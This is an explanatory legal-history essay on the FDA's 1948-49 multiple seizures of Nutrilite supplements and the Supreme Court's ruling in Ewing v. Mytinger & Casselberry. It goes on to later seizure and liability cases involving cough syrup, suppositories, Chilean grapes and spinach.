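The company added six pages to complete the shortened booklet and used the resulting 42-page edition from about the start of December. A. G. Murray, an administrative officer at the FDA, brought this edition to the commissioner, Paul Dunbar, who found it misleading on December 9. Dunbar read only the passages Murray pointed out and relied on Murray's account of the rest.

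Between December 15 and January 4, the government made another seizure in Belleville and others in Spokane, Seattle, Clarkfield (Minnesota), St. Petersburg (Florida) and Chicago. FDA staff mimeographed the booklets so that federal prosecutors could file the suits more quickly.

Sources disagree about the number of seizures. The trial judges listed ten, dated from October 6, 1948, to January 4, 1949, but elsewhere in the same findings referred to eleven. The Supreme Court counted eleven seizures and eleven suits between September and December 1948. Ten is more likely. In its formal answer to the company's complaint, the government referred to ten suits against ten shipments, and the National Library of Medicine's *Alleged misbranding of Nutrilite Food Supplement* also records ten. Chief Judge Fake (1950), in *United States v. 91 Packages, Etc.*, a ruling on where to try the suits, wrote of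 "some ten." The eleventh may come from counting Chicago twice, because the trial judges dated that seizure to both January 3 and January 4. The Supreme Court's September date fits Crawford's approvals better than any date on the trial judges' list.

The company sued the officials on December 30, 1948. In late January, Judge David Pine held that the decisions by Crawford, Larrick and Dunbar were unlawful, because the Act gave the power to make them to the Administrator, who could not delegate it. Pine also called the officials' actions "shocking" and "harsh." The trial judges dated his ruling January 24, while the National Library of Medicine notice gives January 26. All ten seizures took place before either date. The Act would have allowed one of them without a finding of probable cause, but the other nine depended on the decisions Pine held unlawful.

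Pine had made a more senior official, acting Administrator J. Donald Kingsley, responsible for the decision. On January 28, at Dunbar's request, Kingsley made three replacement decisions that matched the earlier ones word for word. He had not read all three editions and was not sure which ones he had had before him. The company had twice asked him for a hearing and warned that a mistake could put it out of business, but he refused both times. He discussed Pine's ruling only with his own lawyer and with Dunbar and Crawford, two of the men whose decisions Pine had just rejected.

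### The evidence the officials used and ignored

All four officials said they had relied on written findings by Dr. Robert Butz, an FDA employee. The government did not call Butz at the trial, so the company had to subpoena him for a deposition, in which he took back some of his findings. He had worked from excerpts of the 58-page edition and had never seen an analysis of what Nutrilite contained. He had consulted four FDA doctors about vitamins and minerals in general, but not about Nutrilite. The judges concluded that the officials had acted arbitrarily in relying on him.

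That seems too harsh for the 58-page edition. An expert does not need a chemical analysis to doubt that vitamins and alfalfa relieve feeblemindedness, and he can judge a claim about diabetes from an excerpt. Butz's findings were much less useful against the two later editions, which no longer had the case histories. Those had to be judged by what ordinary readers would conclude from general talk about illness and nutrition.

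The FDA had evidence on whether the booklet misled buyers. It had surveyed people who bought and used Nutrilite, and according to the judges, those interviewed uniformly understood it to be a food supplement and not a treatment for disease. The report was in the files when Dunbar and Kingsley made their decisions, but neither considered it. The judges did not record how many people the FDA had interviewed or what it had asked them, so the survey may not have settled the matter. Even so, the officials should have read it before deciding that the booklet was misleading.

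The most damaging evidence was a memorandum from Murray to the FDA's field operations division. It described a plan to "keep the pressure" on the company with seizures until a court stopped them or the criminal case came to trial. Larrick admitted that this accurately described the agency's policy. Murray was in the courtroom, but the government did not call him to explain the memorandum.

The FDA could have defended the plan on the grounds that a single seizure would hardly have affected sales by more than 5,000 distributors, and that the company was still using a booklet officials considered misleading. But the company had dropped the disputed pages on the day it learned which they were, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the FDA never told it what to change in the rest. If the FDA wanted the booklet corrected, telling the company what to change would have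 been the easiest step. Murray's plan also made the end of the seizures depend on events in court, whatever the company did to its booklet in the meantime.

In April 1949 the company asked a federal court in New Jersey to move all ten suits to Los Angeles. The government opposed the transfer and argued on September 19 that it did not want the cases tried there. Three days later it filed its own suit over the same booklet in the same Los Angeles court. The judges found that it had done this deliberately to increase the harm to the company.

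### The damage to the business

The supplements seized in the ten suits were worth $6,822.17. After the first seizure, the company lost about $100,000 a month in sales. By the time it sued at the end of December, it had lost nearly $300,000, about forty times the value of the seized goods.

The judges blamed the seizures for the whole loss. Frightened distributors worked less or resigned, and newspaper and magazine reports drove customers away. The FDA also asked state and local health authorities to block sales of Nutrilite in places including New York, New Jersey, Florida and Washington State, which had much the same effect. But some of the loss may have come from the recent removal of case histories from a booklet that distributors used in two-fifths of first sales, which may have made Nutrilite harder to sell. Lost sales are also larger than lost profits, although the company had the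 further costs of hiring lawyers and posting a bond in each of the ten suits.

The Nutrilite company could not recover any of this money. The officials admitted that no law required or even allowed them to reimburse it, even if it won every suit. It could get back only the seized supplements, worth $6,822.17, and the judges found that these would be unsaleable by then. Peckham had upheld the Chicago ordinance in 1908 partly because the owner of good food could sue the officials for what they destroyed. The Nutrilite company was also entitled to a later hearing, but winning it would have repaired almost none of the damage.

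### The ruling of December 1949

After Kingsley's decisions, Pine dismissed the suit but let the company amend it to challenge the Act itself, which meant that three judges had to hear it. In March 1949 one of them, Edward Tamm, temporarily barred further seizures, and in April all three paused every pending suit except the first. The government asked the Supreme Court to prevent a trial, arguing that the judges had no power to decide whether the booklet was misleading. The Court refused, and the trial took place in October.

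The judges issued their findings and ruling on December 14, 1949. They held that the Fifth Amendment required a hearing on probable cause for the company before officials could make multiple seizures over misleading labeling. They struck down only that part of the provision, so officials could still make multiple seizures without a hearing when they had probable cause to believe that a product was dangerous to health or that its labeling was fraudulent.

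The judges also held that the officials had acted arbitrarily and oppressively. They found that there had been no emergency and that the officials had never claimed one. The finding of no emergency is well supported, because the FDA had known about Nutrilite since 1939 and had held a copy of the booklet since December 1946. After waiting that long, the agency could not claim that it had no time for a hearing, as was also true of New York City and the bulging building in *Burtnieks*.

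The judges went further and found that none of the three editions was misleading in any respect. They permanently barred the officials from bringing or continuing any case based on a claim that they were. This is the weakest part of the ruling. The judges wrote that the FDA had to read the booklets as a whole, without taking statements out of context, but their findings never mention the case histories. A reader with diabetes might have paid more attention to one story about diabetes than to the rest of the booklet. The judges also did not need to decide whether the booklets were misleading, because the company could have had a right to an earlier hearing even if it would have lost that hearing.

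The Supreme Court reversed the ruling on May 29, 1950, because it considered the hearing in the seizure suits sufficient, but it did not reject any of the forty-three findings.

### Settlement and a new sales pitch

Tamm lifted the injunction in July 1950, so the seizure suits could go ahead. The company again tried and failed to have them moved to Los Angeles. The court sent them to the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco, one of the two cities the government had offered in November 1948.

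The seizure cases never came to trial. The two sides settled them through consent decrees, which are court orders that don't rule on who was right, and the seized supplements went to charities. Donating them made sense if the booklet was the only problem, since people could safely take Nutrilite without it. Because the cases were settled, the company never got the later hearing that the Supreme Court had relied on.

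The government's own suit in Los Angeles, which also named the manufacturer, Nutrilite Products, ended the same way. The National Library of Medicine's *Action to enjoin and restrain interstate shipment of Nutrilite Food Supplement* (1951) records the result as an injunction by consent. According to Judge Fahy in *Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1962), the decree, dated April 6, 1951, barred the company from distributing Nutrilite with certain books, pamphlets and a film, or with anything implying that it could cure any of about fifty-four diseases and conditions. The decree also listed permitted claims and allowed the company to send future sales material to the FDA for comment. The criminal case ended as part of the settlement.

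The FDA got the court order it had wanted against the company's claims of cures, and could enforce it if the company made them again. The company finally got a list of what it could and could not say, roughly what its lawyer had asked for in his unanswered letter of October 1948.

The company then used the decree in its advertising. In a memorandum, it told distributors to be proud of the decree, because "none of your competitors has such a document," and confident because a federal judge had approved it. In a pamphlet, it presented the decree as a tribute. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, charged the company with misrepresenting an order that restricted its advertising as official approval of its product. It also charged the company with implying that no other vitamin seller could send its sales material to the FDA for comment. The Commission pointed out that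 sellers could do this even before the decree. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld these findings in 1962. One of the three judges disagreed with the part of the decision about the company's exclusive contracts with distributors, but not with this part.

By then the company had about 80,700 distributors. Its Nutrilite sales grew from $9.9 million in 1951 to $26.5 million in 1956, then fell to $19.1 million in 1958. The trial judges had predicted that further seizures would destroy the business before any court could rule on the booklet. The later sales do not disprove this, because Tamm's order stopped the seizures in March 1949 and the parties settled within a year of the Supreme Court's decision.

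## Ewing v. Mytinger &amp; Casselberry (1950): the Supreme Court's ruling and its reach

In May 1950, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Nutrilite company in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry*. It held that officials did not have to hear the company before deciding on multiple seizures, and that the company could not challenge their decision in a separate suit. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for five of the eight justices who took part. Harold Burton agreed with the result but gave no reasons, and Robert Jackson and Felix Frankfurter dissented. Tom Clark, who had been Attorney General when the company sued, took no part. The National Library of Medicine notice lists him among the defendants.

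### One suit or many

Section 304(a) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act usually limits the government to one condemnation suit per alleged misbranding, with two exceptions. The first applies once the government has won a criminal, injunction or condemnation case over the same misbranding. The government can then seize the product wherever it finds it.

The other exception, which officials used against Nutrilite, requires only that the Administrator find probable cause. That finding, made without a hearing, lifts the limit just as a court judgment would.

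The limit applies only to misbranding. The government can seize adulterated food, such as rotten food, in any number of places without a special finding. The exception lets officials seize some misbranded goods in many places too. Both exceptions remain in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* in almost the same words, although the Secretary of Health and Human Services now has the power to make the finding.

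### From the finding to the trial

The finding alone does not authorize a seizure. Only the United States can sue under the Act, so the agency must ask the Justice Department to file suit, and the department may refuse. If it agrees, a federal prosecutor files a complaint in the district where the goods are and obtains a warrant, and a U.S. marshal seizes them. Anyone who wants to defend the goods must file a sworn claim stating an interest in them, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), and if nobody does, the government wins by default.

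The case then follows the procedure for suits against ships, except that either side can demand a jury on disputed facts. Some cases never reach a jury. In 2011, for example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided *United States v. Undetermined Quantities of 57 Articles of Drugs* by summary judgment, which a court grants when it finds no real dispute about the important facts.

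An owner facing several suits over the same issue can have them combined into one trial. The owner may choose any district where one of the suits is pending, or agree on another with the government. If no order to combine the suits follows within a reasonable time, the owner can ask a court to pick a district "of reasonable proximity" to its main place of business. That district need not be the owner's own, and the Nutrilite company, which wanted Los Angeles, got Northern California.

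A case about an herbal remedy called Nue-Ovo shows what such a trial could involve. Its maker, based in Portland, Oregon, sold it for arthritis, rheumatism and similar complaints. Marshals seized about 600 packages in Kansas City in November 1944 and later seized more elsewhere. The courts combined four cases for one jury trial. In *Research Laboratories v. United States*, Judge Garrecht (1948) recounted that a doctor from the University of California testified that after two months on Nue-Ovo, five of her patients were no better and one felt better. A woman whose letter of praise appeared in the labeling swore that she had never written it. The jury found against the product, and the appeals court held that ample evidence supported the verdict.

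The jury could examine the claims far more thoroughly than an official reading a booklet. But the appeals court did not rule until April 1948, more than three years after the first seizure, and a company could lose most of its customers in that time.

### No hearing before the finding

Douglas first held that due process did not require a hearing before officials made the finding. He called the finding "merely the statutory prerequisite to the bringing of the lawsuit." It had no effect until the Attorney General chose to act on it, and the owner could then have a full hearing in court. The Court had already ruled that an agency could make preliminary decisions without a hearing if it held one before its final order took effect. Douglas thought the Nutrilite case was easier because the agency was only deciding whether there should be a lawsuit.

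Douglas's reasoning does not account for the seizure. In the situation he described, the hearing comes before the agency's order affects anyone, but the Nutrilite company lost possession of its goods at the start of each suit, before any hearing. In an ordinary lawsuit, the defendant usually keeps its property until the court has ruled.

Douglas also gave the Attorney General's discretion more weight than it deserved in this case. Government lawyers had filed nine suits without catching that the officials who made the underlying findings had, as Judge Pine later held, no power to make them. A prosecutor also depends heavily on the agency. Under the FDA manual, the agency's staff draft both the complaint and the letter asking the prosecutor to file it. The prosecutor can still refuse, but is unlikely to know the evidence as well as the people who collected it.

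Douglas wrote more broadly that an opportunity for a hearing "at some stage" is enough where only property is at stake. He cited cases on tax collection and wartime rent and price controls. He conceded that multiple seizures could irreparably damage a business. But he reasoned that many lawsuits can do serious harm before anyone wins them, and that the Constitution had never required the government to prove its case before suing.

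### How far the grand jury comparison goes

Douglas compared the finding to an indictment. A grand jury decides, without hearing the accused, whether there is probable cause to believe he committed a crime. Officers can then arrest him and hold him for trial, and his reputation may suffer even if he is acquitted. If the government can do this to a person without a prior hearing, it is hard to see why it would need one before starting a lawsuit over vitamins.

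The comparison to an indictment is a good defense of the first seizure, but the company had not asked the courts to dismiss that suit, only the others. An indictment normally leads to one trial in one place, while the finding let officials open multiple suits over the same booklet before any court had ruled on it.

Grand jurors are also citizens who do not work for the prosecutor, whereas FDA officials made the Nutrilite findings themselves, and two of them had not read the whole booklet. Douglas's other example, a prosecutor who files charges without a grand jury, is a closer comparison. But a defendant can often get bail before trial, while seized goods usually stay in custody.

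The Act treated criminal charges differently from seizures. It had given the company a hearing in 1947 before the government sought an indictment, but it provided none before multiple seizures. The difference is sensible because a prosecution punishes something that has already happened and can usually wait, while a dangerous product may hurt more people every day it stays on sale. But this reason depends on urgency, and the trial judges had found that there was no emergency over Nutrilite.

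### From rotten food to a misleading booklet

Douglas placed the seizures in the tradition of destroying property without a hearing to protect public health, although he did not cite the Chicago poultry case. He saw no constitutional bar to Congress extending that power to consumer protection. He reasoned that even harmless products could hurt people if companies sold them as "panaceas for man's ills," and that misleading labels might do the most damage. He wrote that it was up to Congress, not the Court, to weigh those dangers.

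Justice Douglas was right that a harmless product can be dangerous because of what its seller says about it. A person with diabetes who relies on alfalfa capsules instead of treatment could be hurt as badly as someone who eats rotten poultry. The seizure of Nutrilite was also less drastic than what the Chicago ordinance allowed, which was for inspectors to destroy food before any hearing. A court kept the supplements until the case ended, so the company could have had its hearing before they were destroyed.

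The comparison is weaker on the need to act before a hearing. A company can correct a booklet, but nobody can make rotten poultry safe to eat, and a ruling does not help a customer who has already eaten it. Nutrilite's distributor had withdrawn the case histories on the day it learned that the FDA objected to them, and later seizures concerned what was left. Douglas did not ask whether hearing the company before those seizures would have put anyone at risk.

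His reasoning also applies well beyond false cures. The Act covers labeling that is misleading "to the injury or damage of the purchaser," and a buyer can be injured by paying too much. If courts must accept Congress's view of how serious that injury is, Congress could allow multiple seizures over claims that risk only financial harm.

Douglas also treated the opportunity for a later hearing as enough, without considering that the company could not recover its lost sales even if it won.

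### No separate review of the finding

Second, the Court held that the trial judges had no jurisdiction to review the finding of probable cause. Douglas repeated that the finding had no legal force of its own. He added that the Act expressly allowed courts to review several other decisions, such as a refusal to approve a new drug, but did not list this one. He inferred that Congress wanted courts to consider probable cause only within the seizure suits.

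He argued mainly that if one court could stop multiple seizures until it had heard a company's objections, the public would lose the quick protection Congress had provided. It did not matter that Nutrilite was harmless, because the same rule would apply to a company selling something dangerous. Congress had weighed the risk to the public against a "temporary interference" with a seller's business and chosen to allow quick seizures.

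The history of the case supports him. Court orders held off further seizures of Nutrilite for sixteen months, and the company asked for more time. Douglas refused to delay the ruling's effect in June 1950, Judge Tamm refused in July, and the Supreme Court declined to rehear the case in October. A seller of a poisonous drug could have used the same steps to keep it on the market.

But a court can have the power to hear a case without having to stop the seizures in the meantime. Judges have discretion over injunctions, so a judge could let seizures of a dangerous drug continue but block a tenth seizure over a booklet. Douglas feared that judges would use this discretion badly or slowly. The Nutrilite trial gave him some reason for this fear, because the judges went beyond ruling on the officials' conduct and declared every edition of the booklet truthful.

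Douglas said that the right to combine the suits protected the company. Combining them would spare it from defending ten cases in ten places, but would not bring back customers who had left because of the seizures. The company could also argue in the later suits that officials had lacked probable cause and that the one-suit limit therefore applied, but by the time a court agreed, the goods would have been off the shelves for months.

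### The two dissents

Jackson assumed that the law was valid as written and asked whether officials had misused it. He noted that the trial judges' findings summarized a 1,500-page record and rested largely on undisputed evidence or evidence from the government. In substance, the judges found that officials had brought suits in widely separated places to harass the company and its dealers, intending to damage the business before any trial. The majority neither rejected nor discussed these findings.

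Jackson thought this raised a serious question about whether officials had denied the company due process or abused the process of the courts. He added that the Supreme Court had protected the government itself from fighting many suits at once, in a case where the harm was less obvious. He called the company's argument "not frivolous, to say the least," and refused to join a decision that ignored it, though he did not say that the company should win.

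Frankfurter agreed with the majority more than Jackson did, accepting Douglas's reading of both the Constitution and the Act, including Congress's power to let officials bring multiple suits over harmless drugs sold with false claims. But he could not answer Jackson's argument. He thought Congress had not stopped a company from trying to prove that officials had gone beyond "the broadest bounds of fair discretion," though he expected such claims to be rare and seldom successful. He also thought the Court should not say that the trial judges lacked the power to hear the case unless the findings of abuse had no support in the evidence.

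None of the eight justices voted to strike down the provision, and the dissenters did not defend the part of the trial judges' ruling that had done so. They disagreed with the majority about the remedy for abuse, and here they had the better argument. Douglas wrote that officials do not need a court's approval before using their discretion, even though they may abuse it. That is a good answer to a company that merely fears abuse, but the Nutrilite company said the abuse had already happened, and the three trial judges had found that it had.

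Frankfurter's position would still have been hard to apply. Any company facing repeated seizures could accuse officials of harassment, and judges would need time to examine the officials' motives. The Nutrilite case took almost ten months to come to trial. A court could have reduced that problem by letting seizures continue until a company produced strong evidence of abuse, such as the FDA memorandum about keeping up "the pressure." Neither dissent worked out a test like this.

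### Abbott Laboratories and challenges to regulations

The government later relied on *Ewing* in a different kind of dispute, over an FDA regulation that required drug companies to print a prescription drug's established name every time its brand name appeared on labels and in advertisements. Thirty-seven manufacturers and their trade association sued before the regulation was enforced, arguing that Congress had not given the FDA the power to require the name every time. The government argued that, under *Ewing*, they had to wait for enforcement.

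In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labeling regulation before it was enforced against them. Justice John Marshall Harlan II wrote that *Ewing* was "quite clearly correct" but had no bearing on a challenge to a regulation. He reasoned that a finding of probable cause concerns one company's product and has no effect until the government brings a suit, in which the company can contest the finding. A regulation binds a whole industry once it takes effect, and companies that disobey it risk penalties. Blocking a seizure would also delay action against goods already on sale, while ruling on this regulation required only an interpretation of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

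Harlan praised *Ewing* but disagreed with some of its reasoning. Douglas had inferred from the Act's list of reviewable decisions that Congress did not want courts to review the others. The government argued similarly in *Abbott*, and Harlan rejected the argument. He quoted a legal scholar who thought such lists were too weak a basis for denying review, and he required "clear and convincing evidence" that Congress meant to deny it. After *Abbott*, the rule in *Ewing* rests mainly on Douglas's other two points, that a finding has no effect by itself and that seizures need to be quick.

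*Abbott* did not give companies an automatic right to early review. Courts still consider whether the issue is ready for a decision and how much harm waiting would cause. In *Toilet Goods*, decided the same day, the Supreme Court agreed that the Act allowed suits before enforcement but held that a challenge to a different regulation had come too soon.

### Cough syrup: Parke, Davis v. Califano

The difference between challenging a rule and challenging a seizure mattered in Parke, Davis & Company's dispute with the FDA over its cough syrup, Benylin. The company had sold Benylin by prescription since 1948 and wanted to sell it without one. In March 1975 an FDA lawyer wrote to the company that there was "almost no possibility" of legal action at that time, because an expert panel had judged the active ingredient safe and effective, but he warned that the FDA might later disagree with the panel.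 The company began selling the syrup over the counter that September.

The FDA later disagreed. On November 26, 1976, its staff received instructions to draft complaints for seizures in thirteen districts. The company sued three days later, and over the next two days the government filed cases and seized Benylin in Texas, Illinois and Minnesota. A federal judge in Michigan then blocked the seizures. He found that the letter had in effect approved the sales and that the FDA's sudden change was arbitrary.

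The Sixth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Michigan, reversed. In *Parke Davis Co. v. Califano* (1977), Judge Lively held that a decision to start seizures was no different from the finding in *Ewing*, so the trial judge could not review it. He accepted that the trial judge could consider the company's objections to the FDA's regulations and procedures, but held that the judge was wrong to block the seizures when the company could raise them all in the seizure suits, where it had not filed any defense.

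This extended *Ewing* from a formal finding of probable cause to the general decision to begin enforcement. It also left companies that relied on an FDA lawyer's statements with little protection. Still, the letter had plainly warned Parke, Davis of the risk, and the company was seeking approval for its product through another procedure that included a hearing. Its position was much weaker than it would have been with an unconditional promise.

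### Suppositories: United States v. Alcon Laboratories

*Ewing* is easier to defend when the product may really be dangerous. Alcon Laboratories had sold WANS, a prescription suppository for nausea, for about twenty-five years. In March 1978 the FDA told the company that an advisory committee had received reports of severe and sometimes fatal reactions in children who took drugs with the same two ingredients. The FDA said that WANS needed approval as a new drug and warned that the agency might seize it. The company disagreed, offered new labeling and met with officials twice, but the FDA was not persuaded.

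In September the government seized about 453,900 suppositories. Alcon kept making and selling others, so the FDA asked a federal court in Puerto Rico to stop all sales. The judge refused to stop them immediately and set a trial for May 1979, which never took place. After a second seizure in January 1980, he sent the dispute back to the FDA for a formal hearing, told the agency to take no further action before that hearing, and canceled the seizures.

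The First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and most of New England, overturned all three parts of this order. In *United States v. Alcon Laboratories* (1981), Judge Campbell held that *Ewing* prevented courts from interfering with an FDA decision to begin enforcement "whatever the precise context," even though this case was about an unapproved drug and not a misleading label. The trial judge also could not return the suppositories before deciding whether selling them was illegal. If a seizure was plainly frivolous, the right response was to decide the case quickly.

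Campbell also rejected holding a hearing at the FDA first. The Act did not require one, and it would have done Alcon little good, because the company would have had to wait for a ruling from an agency that already disagreed with it while the seized goods stayed in custody. In court, the FDA had to prove its case. Campbell observed that the question would have been settled long before if the trial had been held in May 1979.

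The case shows why the FDA wants this power and how using it can hurt a company. Marshals seized only the suppositories they found, and Alcon could keep selling the rest. If the drug was killing children, repeated seizures were one of the few ways to protect them before the trial. But nearly two and a half years after the first seizure, no court had decided whether Alcon was breaking the law, partly because the company itself had asked to send the case back to the FDA.

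### What happened to the harassment claim

Jackson complained in dissent that the *Ewing* majority had ignored the evidence of harassment. Later courts took the majority's silence as a rejection of the argument. When Alcon argued that repeated seizures could ruin a company, Campbell said *Ewing* had already settled the point, and cited Jackson's dissent to show that the argument had been before the Court. The Third Circuit had been more explicit in *Pharmadyne Laboratories, Inc. v. Kennedy* (1979), reading *Ewing* as barring an injunction even where a trial court had found that the government meant to harass and injure the manufacturer.

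The Third Circuit noted that its own case had no finding of deliberate harassment, so it did not have to decide what should happen when there is one. But its reading of *Ewing* is hard to dispute, because the trial judges there had found deliberate harassment and granted an injunction, which the Supreme Court threw out. A company making the same claim today would have to persuade a court that the justices left the question open even though they ruled against the company that raised it.

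### What a company can ask a court to do today

A company that expects a seizure can do little in court to prevent it. It cannot demand a hearing before officials make their finding, and under *Ewing* it cannot sue separately to overturn the finding. If its objection is to a regulation, it may be able to challenge the regulation first, as the drug manufacturers did in *Abbott*. It can also try to fix the problem before the FDA acts. According to the FDA manual, if a judge asks why staff seized goods over an easily corrected violation, they should answer that the owner had refused to correct it after a warning.

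Once marshals have seized the goods, the owner can defend them in court and demand a jury. It can argue that the goods are lawful, that officials ignored the one-suit limit, or that the seizure violated the Constitution. The court must also let the owner obtain a representative sample before trial and a copy of any laboratory analysis behind the case, which the poultry company in Chicago had no right to.

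The owner can ask for several suits to be tried together and decided quickly. Under *Alcon*, it cannot expect to get the goods back before the court decides whether they are lawful. If the owner loses, the court can have the goods destroyed or sold, or let the owner post a bond and relabel them under FDA supervision. The owner pays for the supervision, court costs and storage.

If the owner wins, the government must release the goods, but the seizure section of the U.S. Code provides no payment for lost sales or spoiled stock. So even a company confident of winning at trial may prefer to settle early, especially if it is losing customers.

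## When officials were wrong: Chilean grapes, spinach and tomatoes

In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago destroy suspect food without a prior hearing, partly because an owner could later sue the officials for the value of any food that had been good. Federal law has since barred most such suits. The FDA acted against spinach in 1962, grapes in 1989 and tomatoes in 2008, each time on evidence that it later withdrew or that others disputed. Only the spinach growers got any money from the government, and that took a special act of Congress.

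### Two grapes in Philadelphia

On March 2, 1989, an anonymous caller told the U.S. embassy in Santiago, Chile, that he had injected cyanide into fruit bound for the United States and Japan. He said he wanted to draw attention to Chilean workers' poor living conditions, according to *Food Tampering* (1990), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Customs officers briefly held Chilean fruit at American ports, but by March 6 the FDA had decided the call was a hoax. After a second call on March 8, the agency began inspecting more fruit.

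The *Almeria Star* reached Philadelphia on March 11 after thirteen days at sea. Inspectors examined about 1,200 crates, less than 1 percent of the cargo, and found three grapes with white rings on the skin. Two looked punctured and the third looked slit. Technicians at the FDA's Philadelphia laboratory mashed the two punctured grapes and tested the mash twice with paper that turns blue when it reacts with cyanide gas. Both tests were positive. A third test measured about 0.003 milligrams of cyanide, too little to make anyone ill.

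The FDA's laboratory in Cincinnati then tested some of the mash and the slit grape, but could not confirm cyanide in either. Tests of other grapes and packing from the same crate were also negative.

The FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, had these conflicting results on March 13 when he stopped imports of Chilean fruit, told grocers to take it off their shelves and urged consumers to destroy any they had at home. The FDA lifted the ban on March 17, after agreeing with Chile on a plan to inspect 5 percent of the fruit. Inspectors never found any more cyanide.

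Chilean exporters put the loss at $333 million, a figure the GAO did not check. The GAO noted that Chile's fruit exports to the United States reached a record the next year. American shoppers had evidently come back, but that did not repay growers who could not sell their 1989 crop. Importers apparently had to pay to destroy or re-export the fruit, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *End of Fruit Ban Brings Relief, Much Confusion*.

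### The dispute over the cyanide test

The GAO hired four outside consultants and concluded that the FDA had tested the grapes properly. The technicians had changed one step of the third test to avoid losing cyanide from such a small sample, and had filled in their worksheets three days late. But they had kept a log, a photograph and the blue test papers from the day of the test. The GAO also thought the commissioner had good reason to act against all the fruit, because the only way to be sure it was safe was to test every piece, which would have destroyed it.

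Manuel Lagunas Solar, who led a cyanide research project at the University of California, Davis, rejected these conclusions in *Revisión del Informe SAO titulado "Contaminación de Fruta"* (1990), a letter to Senator Jesse Helms, who had requested the GAO review. He objected above all that nobody had ever confirmed the positive result. He also questioned whether the grapes could have been poisoned in Chile, because cyanide reacts with the sugars in grapes and gradually disappears. If both grapes contained poison, he estimated, each would have needed an injection of about 5 milligrams there to produce the result found some fifteen days later. He thought a grape could hold only about 1.6 milligrams without leaking and showing damage.

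Lagunas Solar thought the cyanide more likely came from the laboratory. Technicians add cyanide to some samples to check that a test works. He said the analyst who got the positive result had tested one of these samples shortly before, with only one negative sample in between, and suggested that traces could have remained on the glassware.

His calculation is less conclusive than it looks because it depends on how fast cyanide disappears, and experiments gave conflicting results. The GAO cited FDA studies in which refrigerated fruit kept about as much cyanide as the Philadelphia grapes contained. It also cited a study by his own university, done for the Chilean exporters, in which grapes that had absorbed cyanide from neighboring grapes kept it for up to 21 days. The lack of confirmation is a better objection because it doesn't depend on assumptions about chemistry. The evidence does not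 settle whether anyone poisoned the grapes. Young may have been right to act on what he knew that night even if the growers' fruit was safe.

### The growers lose by one vote

The growers first had to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government for money without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to many suits over negligence by federal employees, where a private person would be liable for the same conduct. Anyone suing under the Act must first file a claim with the agency. *Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay*, an article critical of the agency, reports that the Chileans had to file 2,400 claims and that the FDA took the full six months allowed and denied every one. The Chileans then sued for more than $210 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1995).

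The second obstacle was the Act's exception for discretionary functions. The government keeps its immunity against any claim "based upon" an official's policy judgment, even if the official abused his discretion. The exception applies if no law, regulation or fixed policy required a particular action and the official's choice was of a kind that involves public policy. The growers accepted that Young's decision met this test, so they blamed the laboratory instead. They said the technicians had violated the FDA's manual by using up both punctured grapes, which left no untouched piece to check in Cincinnati. They argued that following a laboratory procedure involves no policy judgment.

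A trial judge dismissed the case, and a three-judge appeals panel revived it. The full Third Circuit then reheard it and upheld the dismissal by seven votes to six in *Fisher Bros. Sales, Inc. v. United States* (1995). Judge Walter Stapleton wrote that the growers' claims were based on Young's decision, whatever their complaint said, because that decision was the immediate cause of their losses. To find out whether the laboratory's mistakes had mattered, a court would have to ask what Young would have done with different results. That would mean examining his reasoning in detail, which the exception was meant to prevent. Stapleton added that all policy decisions rest on imperfect information, and that deciding when to stop waiting for more is itself a policy judgment.

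Judge Jane Roth, writing for the six dissenters, compared the laboratory to a lighthouse in a 1955 Supreme Court case. The Coast Guard could choose whether to run the lighthouse, but once it did, it had to take care to keep the light working. Likewise, she argued, the FDA could choose whether to test the grapes, but once it did, it had to test them carefully. Roth also thought a positive result might have left Young no real choice but to withdraw the fruit. She suspected that the growers would struggle to prove that the laboratory, rather than Young, had caused their losses, but she wanted to let them try.

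The GAO's account supports the majority's view that Young had a choice. He questioned the chemists himself before acting, and the FDA consulted the Department of Health and Human Services and the White House. These facts were a reason to rule against the growers after they had presented their evidence, but the court never let them present it. The majority's rule also protects the government no matter how careless a laboratory was, as long as an official with discretion made the decision that caused the damage.

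As in the poultry case, the judges never decided whether the food was safe. The poultry owner could still have asked a jury to decide that in a later suit, but the grape growers' case was already such a suit.

### Spinach and a special act of Congress

The FDA admitted that it had made a mistake about spinach. The Mizokami brothers of Blanca, Colorado, were the country's largest growers of summer spinach. On August 10, 1962, the agency told a Jersey City company that bought from them that two shipments contained heptachlor, a pesticide it did not allow on spinach in any amount. Four days later the government filed a condemnation suit against the 418 bushels left in one of the rail cars.

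The growers said they had never used heptachlor. At their request, a private laboratory and the chemist who had invented the pesticide tested samples of the condemned spinach, and neither found any heptachlor. The FDA then tested another sample with a more sensitive method, and on September 24 it wrote to the growers that its first result had been wrong. The FDA could correct its result because some of the spinach had survived, whereas no untouched piece of the two suspect grapes was left to retest.

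By then the growers had lost sales for more than six weeks and plowed under 335 acres of good spinach. The United States Court of Claims explained in *Mizokami v. United States* (1969) that a suit under the Tort Claims Act would have failed because another exception bars claims arising from misrepresentation. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1961 that this includes careless false statements as well as deliberate ones. The Court of Claims cited a 1959 case in which government agents had wrongly told a man that his cattle were diseased, and he had sold them at a loss. He recovered nothing, unlike the owner of the healthy horse in *Miller v. Horton*.

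The Mizokamis asked Congress for help. The Department of Justice and the department that then included the FDA opposed the request, but in 1964 Congress passed an act letting this one family sue. The judiciary committees wrote that it was "not enough to say" that the person harmed should bear the government's mistake because no general law provided a remedy. The Court of Claims interpreted the act to mean that the government was liable and that the judges were to decide how much of the loss the FDA had caused.

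The government blamed a weak market for fresh spinach. The judges disagreed, because customers normally wanted more of the Mizokamis' spinach than the family could grow. In July 1969, almost seven years after the FDA's apology, the judges awarded $301,974.33 of the $543,879.96 claimed. Most of the award was for the spinach the growers had plowed under. The condemned spinach, together with storage and icing, accounted for only $1,591.30.

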